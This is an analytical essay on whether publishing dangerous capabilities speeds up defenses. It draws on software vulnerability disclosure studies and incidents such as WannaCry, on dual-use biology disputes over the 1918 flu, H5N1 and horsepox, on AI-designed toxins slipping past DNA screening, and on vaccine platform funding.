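Software is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether the spread of a dangerous capability speeds up the defenses against it. Thousands of times a year, someone finds a vulnerability and has to decide whom to tell. Some researchers tell only the company that made the software, others tell everyone, and some also publish a working exploit. Because these decisions and their results have exact dates, software comes closer to allowing a comparison that no army could make, between a weapon that had spread and the same weapon kept secret.

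### The quarrel over disclosure

In the early 1990s, researchers usually reported flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, a clearinghouse at Carnegie Mellon University. The center told the software's maker and published nothing until there was a patch, which sometimes took years. Impatient researchers posted full details of flaws to Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993, and many attached exploits.

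Supporters of publishing exploits saw benefits besides shaming companies, the one Schneier stressed. SC Magazine's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows* explains that they believe publication helps organizations test their own systems and makes a flaw seem more tangible to whoever has to approve the work of fixing it.

Software companies strongly opposed the publication of flaws and attack tools. In October 2001, after several damaging attacks, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response center published an essay called *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He argued that the attackers had used exploits that researchers published, and that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works.

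By then the CERT Coordination Center had settled on a compromise. From October 2000 it gave software makers 45 days to fix a flaw, then published it whether or not they had a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in other companies' software since 2014, normally allows 90 days. Most researchers and companies now accept some version of coordinated disclosure, though they still argue about how long the deadline should be and whether anyone should publish exploits.

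### What a software maker stands to lose

Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, set out the maker's choice as a problem of costs. The maker picks the patch date t that minimizes:

development cost(t) + λ × customers' losses(t)

Rushing a patch raises the maker's development costs, because it has to pull programmers off other work and may ship a patch that breaks something. Customers stay exposed until the patch arrives, but the maker bears only a share of their losses, λ, through lost sales and a damaged reputation. It therefore delays the patch until another day would save it less in development costs than λ times the customers' losses from that day.

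Publication tells more attackers about the flaw, so each day without a patch harms customers more, and the best date for the maker to release one is earlier. If λ is zero, publication does not change that date.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect customers. Suppose a patch developed in t days costs the maker $1 million ÷ t, so a ten-day patch costs $100,000 and a hundred-day patch costs $10,000. Customers lose $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public, and the maker loses a tenth as much as they do.

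| What the researcher does | Patch ready | Customers' losses by then |
|---|---|---|
| Never publishes | Day 100 | $100,000 |
| Publishes at once | Day 32 | About $320,000 |
| Promises to publish on day 45 | Day 45 | $45,000 |

Instant publication gets the patch out in a third of the time, but customers lose three times as much. The deadline does best because the maker wants to avoid the expensive days after publication, so it finishes the patch just in time and the flaw is never public without one. Any deadline between day 32 and day 100 would have this effect, but the maker would miss a shorter one.

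The result would be different for a company that ignores private reports altogether, the kind Schneier had in mind, because losses from a secret flaw would continue indefinitely. The example also covers losses only up to the day the patch comes out, when hardly anyone has installed it.

### How much sooner the patches came

To test their model, Arora and his coauthors collected data on 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. One flaw often affects several companies' products, so the data covered 1,429 cases of a maker deciding when to patch. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was about two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by about 35 days.

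In an earlier version of the work, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) similarly estimated that disclosure made a patch 137% more likely and that instant disclosure brought patches almost 29 days sooner. They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that the CERT Coordination Center had not handled, perhaps because the center had good contacts at the companies and gave them useful analysis. A trusted go-between may therefore speed up patching somewhat, as publicity does, without informing attackers.

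Comparisons of how quickly public and private flaws get patched are easy to get wrong. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016) uses data released by Arora and his coauthors to plot a simple curve of how long flaws went without a patch. Public flaws went unpatched longer than private ones, the opposite of what supporters of disclosure would expect. The blogger suspected that researchers report the most dangerous flaws privately and that software makers fix those first.

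After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in a later version. Most statisticians would hesitate to rely on those percentages, since both models explained less than a quarter of the variation.

The direction of the effect is also doubtful. This kind of model estimates how quickly patches arrive, so the positive effect the blogger reports for private disclosure would ordinarily mean faster patches. The simple curve is still a useful warning that public and private flaws differ in more than who knows about them. Arora and his coauthors controlled for severity but could not control for everything that leads a researcher to publish.

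Deadlines seem to work roughly as the model predicts. Project Zero said in 2019 that makers had met its deadline for about 96% of the flaws it reported to them. It later said that the average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. However, it had no comparison group of makers without a deadline.

### What attackers did in the meantime

If the average customer would otherwise have gone 150 days without protection, getting it 35 days sooner offsets a rise in attacks of about 30% in the harm model.

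Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used decoy computers to measure attacks. On average, flaws that already had a patch drew more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. Attacks rose after a patch was released for a secret flaw but fell after one was released for a flaw that was already public. A patch reveals that the software had a flaw, so customers who don't install the patch may be in more danger than before its release.

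Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied a much larger record, which they describe in LSE Business Review as 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's summary of the research. Ransbotham and Mitra compared flaws that researchers had disclosed to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately.

Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. An earlier analysis by Ransbotham and Mitra, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks after immediate disclosure. They think attackers gave up earlier because defenders put countermeasures in place earlier, and they decline to conclude that private reporting is better.

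This is the best statistical evidence in favor of full disclosure, and it shows full disclosure to be roughly no better or worse overall. The alerts record attempts, and an early attempt is more likely to reach a machine that is not yet protected. Attackers may also have moved on simply because newer flaws appeared. Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) reports that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were coming out, possibly because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

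Every flaw in that comparison eventually became public. The increase in attacks can be far larger when a flaw goes from secret to public. Bilge and Dumitraș (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. They found that the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times after disclosure, as targeted attacks on a few victims turned into mass attacks.

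Two studies offer evidence on how often attackers would have found a flaw without publication. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits. The underlying flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years, and outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a given year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public records to estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws had a second discoverer within a year. RAND's figure may be lower because its exploits came from people who wanted flaws that would last. Both estimates predate AI tools that lead many people to the same flaw at once.

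On either estimate, most newly published flaws were previously unknown to most attackers. But the RAND figures also show a danger of secrecy, since whoever holds one of these exploits can typically use it for years against people who don't know they need protection.

### Whether anyone installed the patches sooner

The most detailed figures on uptake come from two reports by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first, commissioned both reports.

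Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020) followed 473 flaws that became public in 2019 and that attackers went on to use. Organizations typically took a month to fix half of their vulnerable machines and five months to fix 80%. Attackers used only 6% of the flaws against more than 1% of organizations. When an exploit came out before the patch, attacks occurred an average of 47 days earlier.

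Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) used more data and put that lead at 98 days. The analysts advise against giving much weight to the difference between the two numbers, because the gap widens with longer observation.

Publishing an exploit before the patch did not visibly speed up the patch's installation. According to SC Magazine, organizations had patched 46.3% of systems after three months when the exploit came first, and 49.1% when the patch came first. After a year, the figures were 67.8% and 70.6%. Security companies also took longer to produce signatures, the patterns their products use to recognize an attack. The median was 27 days when the exploit came first and four days when the patch came first, probably because coordinated disclosure lets these companies prepare.

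The 98-day lead may partly reflect late patches, because the analysts counted from the day of the patch. If a patch was late, attacks on that flaw would look early even if the attackers had been no quicker than usual. Late patches could also explain the slow installation in Volume 7, which counted from the day the flaw became public, but not in Volume 6, which counted from the day of the patch. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* also reports that security teams took longer after an early exploit, even once they had the patch.

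### Popular flaws

A deeper problem with the Kenna figures is that a flaw in a program every bank uses will attract both criminals and researchers who write exploits. Attacks and exploits would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

In Volume 7's raw figures, about 20% of flaws with public exploit code came under attack, compared with under 3% of the rest. Among the flaws that attackers used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organizations. The analysts found a gap of nearly 30 times when they looked only at flaws that let an intruder run programs on someone else's machine, which are a more uniform group. But some flaws in that group are still much more attractive to attackers than others.

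The analysts write that they ruled out all other explanations for the earlier attacks, but they had tested only two: that early exploits speed up installation, and that they speed up detection. Neither test accounts for attractiveness, although Volume 6 had mentioned the need to control for confounding factors. Ready-made exploits very plausibly bring more attacks, since attackers build them into their own tools, but we can't determine from these data how many more.

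This objection is weaker against the finding about installation. Administrators should also pay more attention to attractive flaws, so early exploits should look helpful, but they didn't. It remains possible that early exploits are concentrated in software that is hard to update.

### The worms and Microsoft

Between 2001 and 2003, several worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread through machines running Microsoft software. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw each one used. Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours in July 2001, about a month after the patch. Slammer reached most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes in January 2003, six months after the patch. Blaster followed that August, less than four weeks after the patch.

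Slammer gave Culp's argument some support. David Litchfield, who discovered the flaw, had published code to demonstrate it, and came to believe the worm's author had used that code as a template. He publicly questioned whether he should release such code again.

Microsoft made major changes in response to the worms. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features, and the company stopped most work on Windows for about two months while thousands of programmers searched their code for flaws. It began releasing patches monthly in October 2003. In August 2004 a major update to Windows XP switched on a firewall by default and prompted users to turn on automatic updates.

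In terms of Arora's model, the worms had raised λ, the share of customers' losses that Microsoft bore. After another worm, Nimda, struck in September 2001, the research firm Gartner advised affected companies to consider replacing Microsoft's web server.

Researchers had been publishing flaws on Bugtraq for eight years by then. That had forced Microsoft to produce many individual patches, but only mass infections made the company change how it wrote and updated its software. The overhaul is therefore better evidence that defenders learn from harm than that the spread of dangerous capability speeds up defenses, though published exploits probably helped some of the worms' authors cause that harm.

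In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan see the recovery from worms as a success for resilience. They credit payments to people who report flaws, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, and improved patching. They point out that nobody had to restrict access to computers. They also think government action on security could plausibly have reduced the damage in the meantime.

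### Attack tools that defenders adopted

In 2003 the researcher HD Moore released Metasploit, a free tool that collects many exploits. It let people carry out attacks they could never have written themselves. It also became a standard tool for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009.

Fuzzers, which look for flaws by feeding a program large amounts of faulty input, were less controversial. Barton Miller and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described an early one in 1990. Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, in 2016, and by August 2023 it had helped projects fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders funded most of the development of these tools.

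Fuzzers and Metasploit help defenders at different stages. When a developer finds a flaw with a fuzzer, one fix removes it from every future copy. Metasploit mostly targets flaws that software makers have already patched. A company can use it to learn that it is exposed, but that company and every other one with the same problem must still fix it themselves.

Nobody knows how many break-ins these tools made possible. Developers announce the flaws they fix, but criminals have no reason to report which free software they used, so the record is bound to make such tools look better than they are. The case for fuzzers is still strong, because a company can run one on its own program before release, when no attacker has a copy.

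### Firesheep

In October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let people with almost no skill take over the social media accounts of others on the same open wireless network. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times within days.

Butler wanted to embarrass websites that encrypted only the login page. Security researchers had warned about this for years, and encryption for whole websites had existed since the 1990s, but website owners had mostly decided it wasn't worth the cost and the slower pages.

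Facebook offered full encryption in January 2011 and Twitter did so in March. At first users had to turn it on in their settings, which few people do. Twitter made encryption the default over the following year, and Facebook finished doing so in July 2013.

Of the four cases, this one best fits the claim about diffusion. The websites had done little when the problem was merely known, but they acted within months of the attack becoming easy. Some of this would have happened anyway, though, since Google had made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep.

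The rest of the web took much longer to adopt encryption. Embarrassment had worked on a few famous companies, but millions of small websites needed someone to make the fix free and easy. Encrypted pages made up less than 40% of page loads at the end of 2015, when a nonprofit project called Let's Encrypt began giving websites the necessary certificates for free. Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about government surveillance had already given people another reason to want encryption.

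### WannaCry

The exploit behind WannaCry came from the US National Security Agency, which had reportedly used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and began to advertise stolen tools in 2016. The agency reportedly then warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the exploit on 14 April.

Up to this point, the prospect of publication had worked as a disclosure deadline is meant to, ending years of secrecy and prompting a fix before most attackers had the exploit.

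WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital and other trusts, and the National Audit Office estimated that the trusts canceled around 19,000 appointments. The health service's technology body had told the trusts in March and April to install the patch. American and British officials later blamed North Korea, which might never have developed the exploit itself.

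Even after this, many organizations did not install the patch. On 27 June, a more destructive program called NotPetya used the same exploit, along with other ways of spreading. By then, the free patch had been available for 15 weeks, and the reason to install it had been in the news for more than six weeks. The White House later estimated NotPetya's cost at about $10 billion.

Some waited for reasons that more alarm would do little to change. A hospital can't easily restart a scanner that patients are using, and the scanner's manufacturer may not support the new version of Windows.

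### Making a fix and installing it

There is fairly good evidence that publication speeds up defense when one party can fix the flaw and has something to lose by leaving it unfixed. Microsoft, for example, could patch Windows, and Facebook could encrypt its own website. A credible deadline brings much of the same benefit and helps attackers less.

Publication does much less to speed up the installation of patches, which depends on thousands of organizations that each have other work to do. In the Kenna data, flaws with early exploits took an average of ten days longer to fix. The type of software mattered far more. Organizations took about 22 days to fix half of their flaws in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. The analysts credit Google's and Microsoft's coordinated disclosure programs and their frequent automatic updates, which leave customers with much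 less to do.

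## Publishing dangerous biological research

Someone who publishes a software flaw can usually identify the company responsible for fixing it, but a biologist who publishes a finding about a dangerous virus usually can't, because no company can update people's immune systems the way it updates software. The finding may still help people who design vaccines or watch for outbreaks, and scientists promised benefits of this kind in the field's best-known disputes. Even where a benefit followed, it may have come from the research rather than its publication, because a laboratory can also share its results privately with health officials.

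### The 1918 influenza virus

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed an estimated 50 million people. In October 2005, American scientists announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they had sequenced the virus's full genome and reconstructed the virus.

The heads of two American health agencies explained the purpose that week in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* (Fauci and Gerberding, 2005). They wrote that the findings could help scientists notice dangerous changes in H5N1, a bird flu that had recently killed 60 people in Southeast Asia, and they expected new targets for drugs and vaccines. CDC's *Reconstruction of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic Virus* also mentions the hope of finding general principles for treating any unusually severe influenza.

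Tu recounts in *Between Publishing and Perishing* that some scientists thought it irresponsible to bring back a devastating virus that no longer existed. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy compared publishing the virus's sequence to publishing the design of an atomic bomb. Fauci and Gerberding answered that the techniques were not new, and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them.

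The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the United States had just set up in response to the anthrax letters of 2001, unanimously endorsed publication. In an editorial in *Science*, the biologist Phillip Sharp suggested that the review should reassure people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*. But the CDC had begun reconstructing the complete virus only in August, so the board could have had at most a few weeks with the results. Paul Keim, later the board's acting chair, told Scientific American in *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* that he had "some regrets" about the decision and wished the board had taken longer.

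Later that October, the government added the reconstructed virus to the list of agents that American laboratories may hold only with federal permission. Less than a month after the papers came out, President Bush also asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic. The papers may have helped prompt the request, but H5N1 was spreading from Asia into Europe that autumn and would have been a reason to ask for the money anyway.

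The medical results are harder to find. Scientists learned a good deal about why the 1918 virus was so deadly, and experiments in mice later suggested that the vaccine for the 2009 influenza pandemic would also protect against it, which would be useful if anyone ever released the virus. But manufacturers made that vaccine from the 2009 virus, using decades-old methods, and no licensed vaccine or drug appears to depend on the reconstruction. Twenty years later, most of the promised medical benefits have not materialized, although Fauci and Gerberding had written that the "certain benefits" of such research far outweighed any "theoretical risks".

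### The H5N1 papers

By 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) had recorded 602 human cases of H5N1, and about 60% of the patients had died. The true death rate may be lower, because mild cases often go unrecorded. Almost all of the recorded patients had caught the virus from birds, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily between humans.

Separate groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each created a form of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. The researchers argued that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for and that vaccine developers could use the results. Critics feared that the new viruses might escape from a laboratory, or that somebody would use the papers to make a weapon.

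In December 2011 the biosecurity board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details, the first time it had advised withholding part of a paper. The following month, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause such experiments, and the pause lasted about a year. A WHO meeting in February urged full publication, and at the end of March the board changed its mind. It supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. Richards's *Flu Review Criticized* describes a letter in which one board member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, criticized the process. Tu reports an allegation that the National Institutes of Health had chosen speakers who favored publication.

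The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export license to publish and could go to prison for up to six years if he published without one. He said at first that he would ignore the demand, but he eventually applied for the license and got it. The papers appeared in May and June 2012.

Several people argued that withholding the details would achieve little. Richard Ebright, a biologist who wanted to stop the research altogether, called publication controls "utterly futile". Other scientists already knew the methods and results by the time the board saw the papers. Science News (2012) argued that anyone skilled enough to make such a virus could do so without the papers, and that influenza would be a nearly uncontrollable weapon. If that is right, publication enabled few additional attackers. It may also have done little to help the most skilled vaccine researchers, who could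 have done similar work themselves. Publication could still help health officials who monitor outbreaks, because they need to know what to look for but do not need to reproduce the experiment.

The board originally wanted to give the details only to people with a legitimate need for them. Both journals' editors said they didn't know how to do this. Tu points out that hundreds of scientists would have qualified, and asks whether such a system would have stopped Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher the FBI identified as the sender of the 2001 letters.

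New rules came quickly. On 29 March 2012, a day before the board reversed itself and a month before either paper appeared, the United States issued a policy requiring federal agencies to review the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes this and other new policies as a response to weaknesses that the controversy had revealed. The prospect of publication was therefore enough to produce the policy, much as the threat of disclosure can make a software company fix a flaw.

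Officials have been revising the rules ever since. The government paused funding for some such experiments in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, and replaced the pause with a special review in 2017. President Trump ordered another overhaul in May 2025.

The H5N1 papers have the best record of aiding countermeasures among the older disputes, though that record is thin. CDC scientists wrote in 2014 that such research had helped them assess bird flu viruses from an outbreak in Cambodia and prepare a candidate strain for a vaccine. Skeptics such as the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied that health agencies collected too few samples to get much early warning this way, and that a mutation that matters in one strain may not matter in another.

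The CDC could also have received the findings in confidence. Open publication made it easier for laboratories in other countries to use them, which has some value because an outbreak could start almost anywhere. But it did not lead to the first H5N1 vaccine, which the United States licensed in 2007, more than four years before the dispute began.

### Horsepox

Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it. Horsepox is a related virus that no longer circulates. David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made horsepox from synthetic DNA, with funding from the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals. They told a WHO committee about the work in 2016 and published it in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018.

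*Policy case study synthesis of horsepox virus 2018* (Berger, 2024) lists the researchers' reasons for synthesizing horsepox virus. They included showing that scientists could synthesize a virus of this family, developing a cancer treatment, and producing a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the researchers' paper would help somebody re-create smallpox. They also doubted that the world needed another smallpox vaccine, or that the drug company Tonix could find enough buyers for one.

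DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall (2017), in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, were less worried about misuse. They judged that even after publication, such work would remain too technically difficult for some people who might want to misuse it.

A committee of editors and outside experts reviewed the horsepox paper for the journal. According to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018), the committee decided unanimously to publish because the methods were already known and the work might lead to better vaccines. In CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*, Evans also said, "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field."

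This defense weakens the case for publication, because if the methods were well known, a detailed account of them did little for vaccine developers either. The new contribution was proof that horsepox could be synthesized. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) called horsepox the largest virus anyone had assembled and wrote that probably no virus was now beyond the reach of synthetic biology. Governments that still thought smallpox was gone for good needed that warning. But the WHO committee had heard it in 2016 and newspapers had reported it in 2017, so it did not depend on publishing the methods in 2018.

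The promised vaccine was still in animal tests when mpox, another relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022. Health services used a vaccine that the Danish company Bavarian Nordic began developing long before the horsepox work.

The paper also didn't lead to a quick rule change like the one in 2012, although it exposed an obvious gap. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explained that the American policy didn't cover privately funded work in another country, and that horsepox wasn't on the list of pathogens. In January 2020, two years after the paper, Tonix announced that it had synthesized a second relative of smallpox. Koblentz observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that no one seemed to notice, so the alarm that was supposed to drive defense had apparently worn off.

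### Why rules came faster than medicines

Officials can write a policy in a few months, and public controversy gives them a reason to hurry. A vaccine needs years of trials, a factory and a buyer. These papers gave companies little reason to expect more vaccine sales, while natural outbreaks gave them far more.

Under these rules, a review of proposed experiments may prevent a laboratory accident or the next alarming paper, but it doesn't make anybody less vulnerable to H5N1. In the harm model, review can reduce the number of attacks or accidents, but it doesn't change T, the time until a defense exists. Much of the defensive response to these publications was therefore an effort to limit further similar research and publication.

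### A flaw in DNA screening

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing an exercise for a workshop on AI and biological security. They found that freely available AI tools could design variants of the poison ricin that screening software at two large DNA makers failed to recognize. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that in some tests the software missed every variant.

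They told a few trusted contacts, including the DNA makers and officials at the White House, and treated the discovery as a zero-day. Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the major screening systems had a first fix within a week or two. The team then spent months testing the software on a wider range of harmful proteins and improving the fixes. Around July 2024, they told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA makers that now has more than 40 members, and explained where to get the updates. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) gave the full account in *Science* two years after the discovery.

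The wider test covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 proteins. An article quoted in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* (2025) reports that, before the fixes, two of the four screening programs did fairly well, one had mixed results and one missed most of the designs. Ticong puts one program's detection rate at about 23%. Developers updated three of the four programs, and average detection afterward was 72%.

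That average includes many designs that probably wouldn't work as poisons. For those that computer predictions rated likeliest to work, the average was 97%. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues had reported the same figure in an earlier version of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 97% is more relevant to safety, but it depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* notes that the team worked entirely on computers, so nobody knows which designs would have been harmful. Natalio Krasnogor, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, told the Science Media Centre that getting from a design to a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

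Deciding what to publish took far longer than the first fix. Some advisers urged the team to disclose everything, others urged restraint, and the reviewers for *Science* asked for details the team had left out. The solution was close to the one the journals had found unworkable in 2012. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that researchers can apply for the sensitive data and code through IBBIS, a biosecurity nonprofit. Its expert committee checks who they are and why they want the material, and those it approves sign an agreement. Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to run this process indefinitely. The process prevents anonymous strangers from downloading the material, though it might still approve a well-placed insider like Ivins.

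NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposes similar controls for the design tools themselves, and *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposes them for a narrow set of data about pathogens.

The fixes came before publication in *Science*, so publication can't have caused them. It may have helped in other ways. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS, who co-wrote the study, said on the podcast that people in the field found it more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained real data. It also gives other researchers an example to follow when they find a similar flaw.

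### Why this worked like a patch

The weakness was in software that a few organizations maintained. They could change it in days and send the new version to DNA makers at almost no cost. They could also measure the improvement by running the same designs through the old and new versions, without putting anyone at risk. A DNA maker that installs the update gives some protection to people who have never heard of it. No comparable fix exists for H5N1. Even if scientists understood the virus perfectly, someone would still have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people.

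The case also modestly supports the claim about diffusion. The free spread of the AI tools created the danger but also let defenders find it, and they responded before any known attack. But the response required only two researchers with access to the right companies, not widespread alarm.

DNA screening software gets little testing against real attackers. Companies learn about many software flaws because criminals keep trying to break in, but James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins. Diggans would like the study repeated every six months because AI tools keep improving. Schneier expects AI's ability to design something deadly to improve faster than its ability to detect it.

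Uptake is a problem here too, because DNA makers have little reason of their own to pay for screening software. Almost all of the danger from unscreened orders falls on other people. Most screening was still voluntary in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026).

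## Vaccine platforms: defenses built before the threat arrives

DNA makers had a first fix within a week or two because they were changing software that already worked. Vaccine developers try to get a similar head start by building platforms, which let them prepare everything that doesn't depend on the disease.

A platform is easier to justify than a vaccine against one rare disease. Suppose each of 20 viruses has a 2% chance of causing an epidemic each year. A company that prepares for only one will probably wait decades for a customer. But the chance that at least one of the 20 breaks out is about 33% a year, so a platform that works against all of them is a much better investment. Its owner can also use it for ordinary products between emergencies. In principle, societies can therefore have a fast defense before any particular threat spreads and frightens people.

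### What developers can reuse

Cells use messenger RNA (mRNA) as instructions for making proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for a protein from the target virus, wrapped in a tiny bubble of fat that protects them and gets them into cells. The cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognize it. To target a different virus, developers change the instructions and keep the rest. Oxford University's ChAdOx1 platform uses a modified chimpanzee cold virus instead of a fat bubble to carry the instructions.

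Developers still have to choose the right protein and the right form of it, because some viral proteins change shape as the virus enters a cell. According to *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023), decades of research on a failed 1966 vaccine against a common lung virus led scientists to discover that the shape before entry is the better target. They had found that shape in a human coronavirus by 2016, so they could work out the equivalent for COVID-19 within weeks. Without this knowledge, developers might have used a platform to produce a poor vaccine quickly.

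A platform helps most with manufacturing, because the equipment and most of the ingredients stay the same from one vaccine to the next. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Serum Institute of India needed only 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient for the first trials of a new Ebola vaccine. Developers can also use earlier trials of other vaccines on the same platform to estimate a dose and the likely side effects, though they must still test each new vaccine for safety.

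Proof that one vaccine works doesn't carry over to the next vaccine built on the same platform. In a standard trial, researchers give some people the vaccine and others a placebo, then wait until enough of them fall ill to compare the groups. Better vaccine design doesn't shorten this wait, because it doesn't make people catch the disease sooner. The main Pfizer–BioNTech trial enrolled about 43,000 people and reached its result after 170 had caught COVID-19, eight of them in the vaccine group.

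After that, somebody has to fill the vials, ship them and find staff to give the injections. The first mRNA vaccines were unusually hard to ship because they needed very cold freezers. People must also agree to take the vaccine, and they may be more suspicious of one that arrived quickly.

Companies need to own a platform and have experience using it. *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems* (Okuyama, 2022) compares BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. BioNTech and Moderna had spent years on mRNA technology and had already tested it in people against other diseases.

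### Anthrax letters and Project BioShield

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The following year, the Bush administration added $4 billion to a biodefense budget of $633 million, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *BARDA wants you*. Officials had funded biodefense when they only feared an attack, but they spent about seven times as much after one happened.

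In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, a $5.6 billion fund meant to give makers of countermeasures a guaranteed customer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that the government could promise to buy products that still needed up to ten years of development.

The first and largest BioShield contract promised a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for a new anthrax vaccine. The vaccine proved unstable, and regulators refused to let a trial begin. The health department canceled the contract in December 2006, as CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract* (2006) reports. BioShield paid mostly on delivery, so the government lost more time than money. A promise to buy had not been enough for a company that first had to solve a hard technical problem. On the day of the cancellation, President Bush signed a law creating the Biomedical Advanced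 Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay companies while they were still developing products.

Stockpiles also go out of date. Government auditors warned in 2007 that the United States could lose $100 million a year as its existing anthrax vaccine expired, according to CIDRAP's *GAO critiques anthrax vaccine procurement, management*.

BioShield's later record is better. ASPR (2024), the office that runs it, reports that the program spent over $12 billion in 20 years and supported 39 products. Regulators had already approved three of them and later approved 22 of the other 36. One was the Bavarian Nordic smallpox vaccine that health services used against mpox in 2022, although nearly all the doses in the American stockpile had expired by then. There hasn't been an attack, so nobody knows how well most of the other products would work in one.

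BioShield mainly paid for products that protect against a single danger, such as anthrax, smallpox or nerve gas, rather than for platforms. Its largest contribution to platforms was indirect, through BARDA.

### Who paid for mRNA vaccines

Lalani and colleagues searched grants and contracts for US public funding that directly supported the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. They found $337 million from 1985 to 2019 and $31.6 billion from January 2020 to March 2022, so only about 1% of the total came before the pandemic.

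| Source of the money before 2020 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| BARDA | $148 million | A Zika vaccine from Moderna |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | $116 million | Basic research and early trials |
| Department of Defense | $72 million | Vaccines to protect troops from infectious disease |

The $337 million is a low estimate. Lalani and colleagues found another $5.9 billion in indirectly related NIH grants, and they didn't count spending by private companies or other governments. Canada helped pay for the fat bubbles, and Germany funded the scientists who later founded BioNTech.

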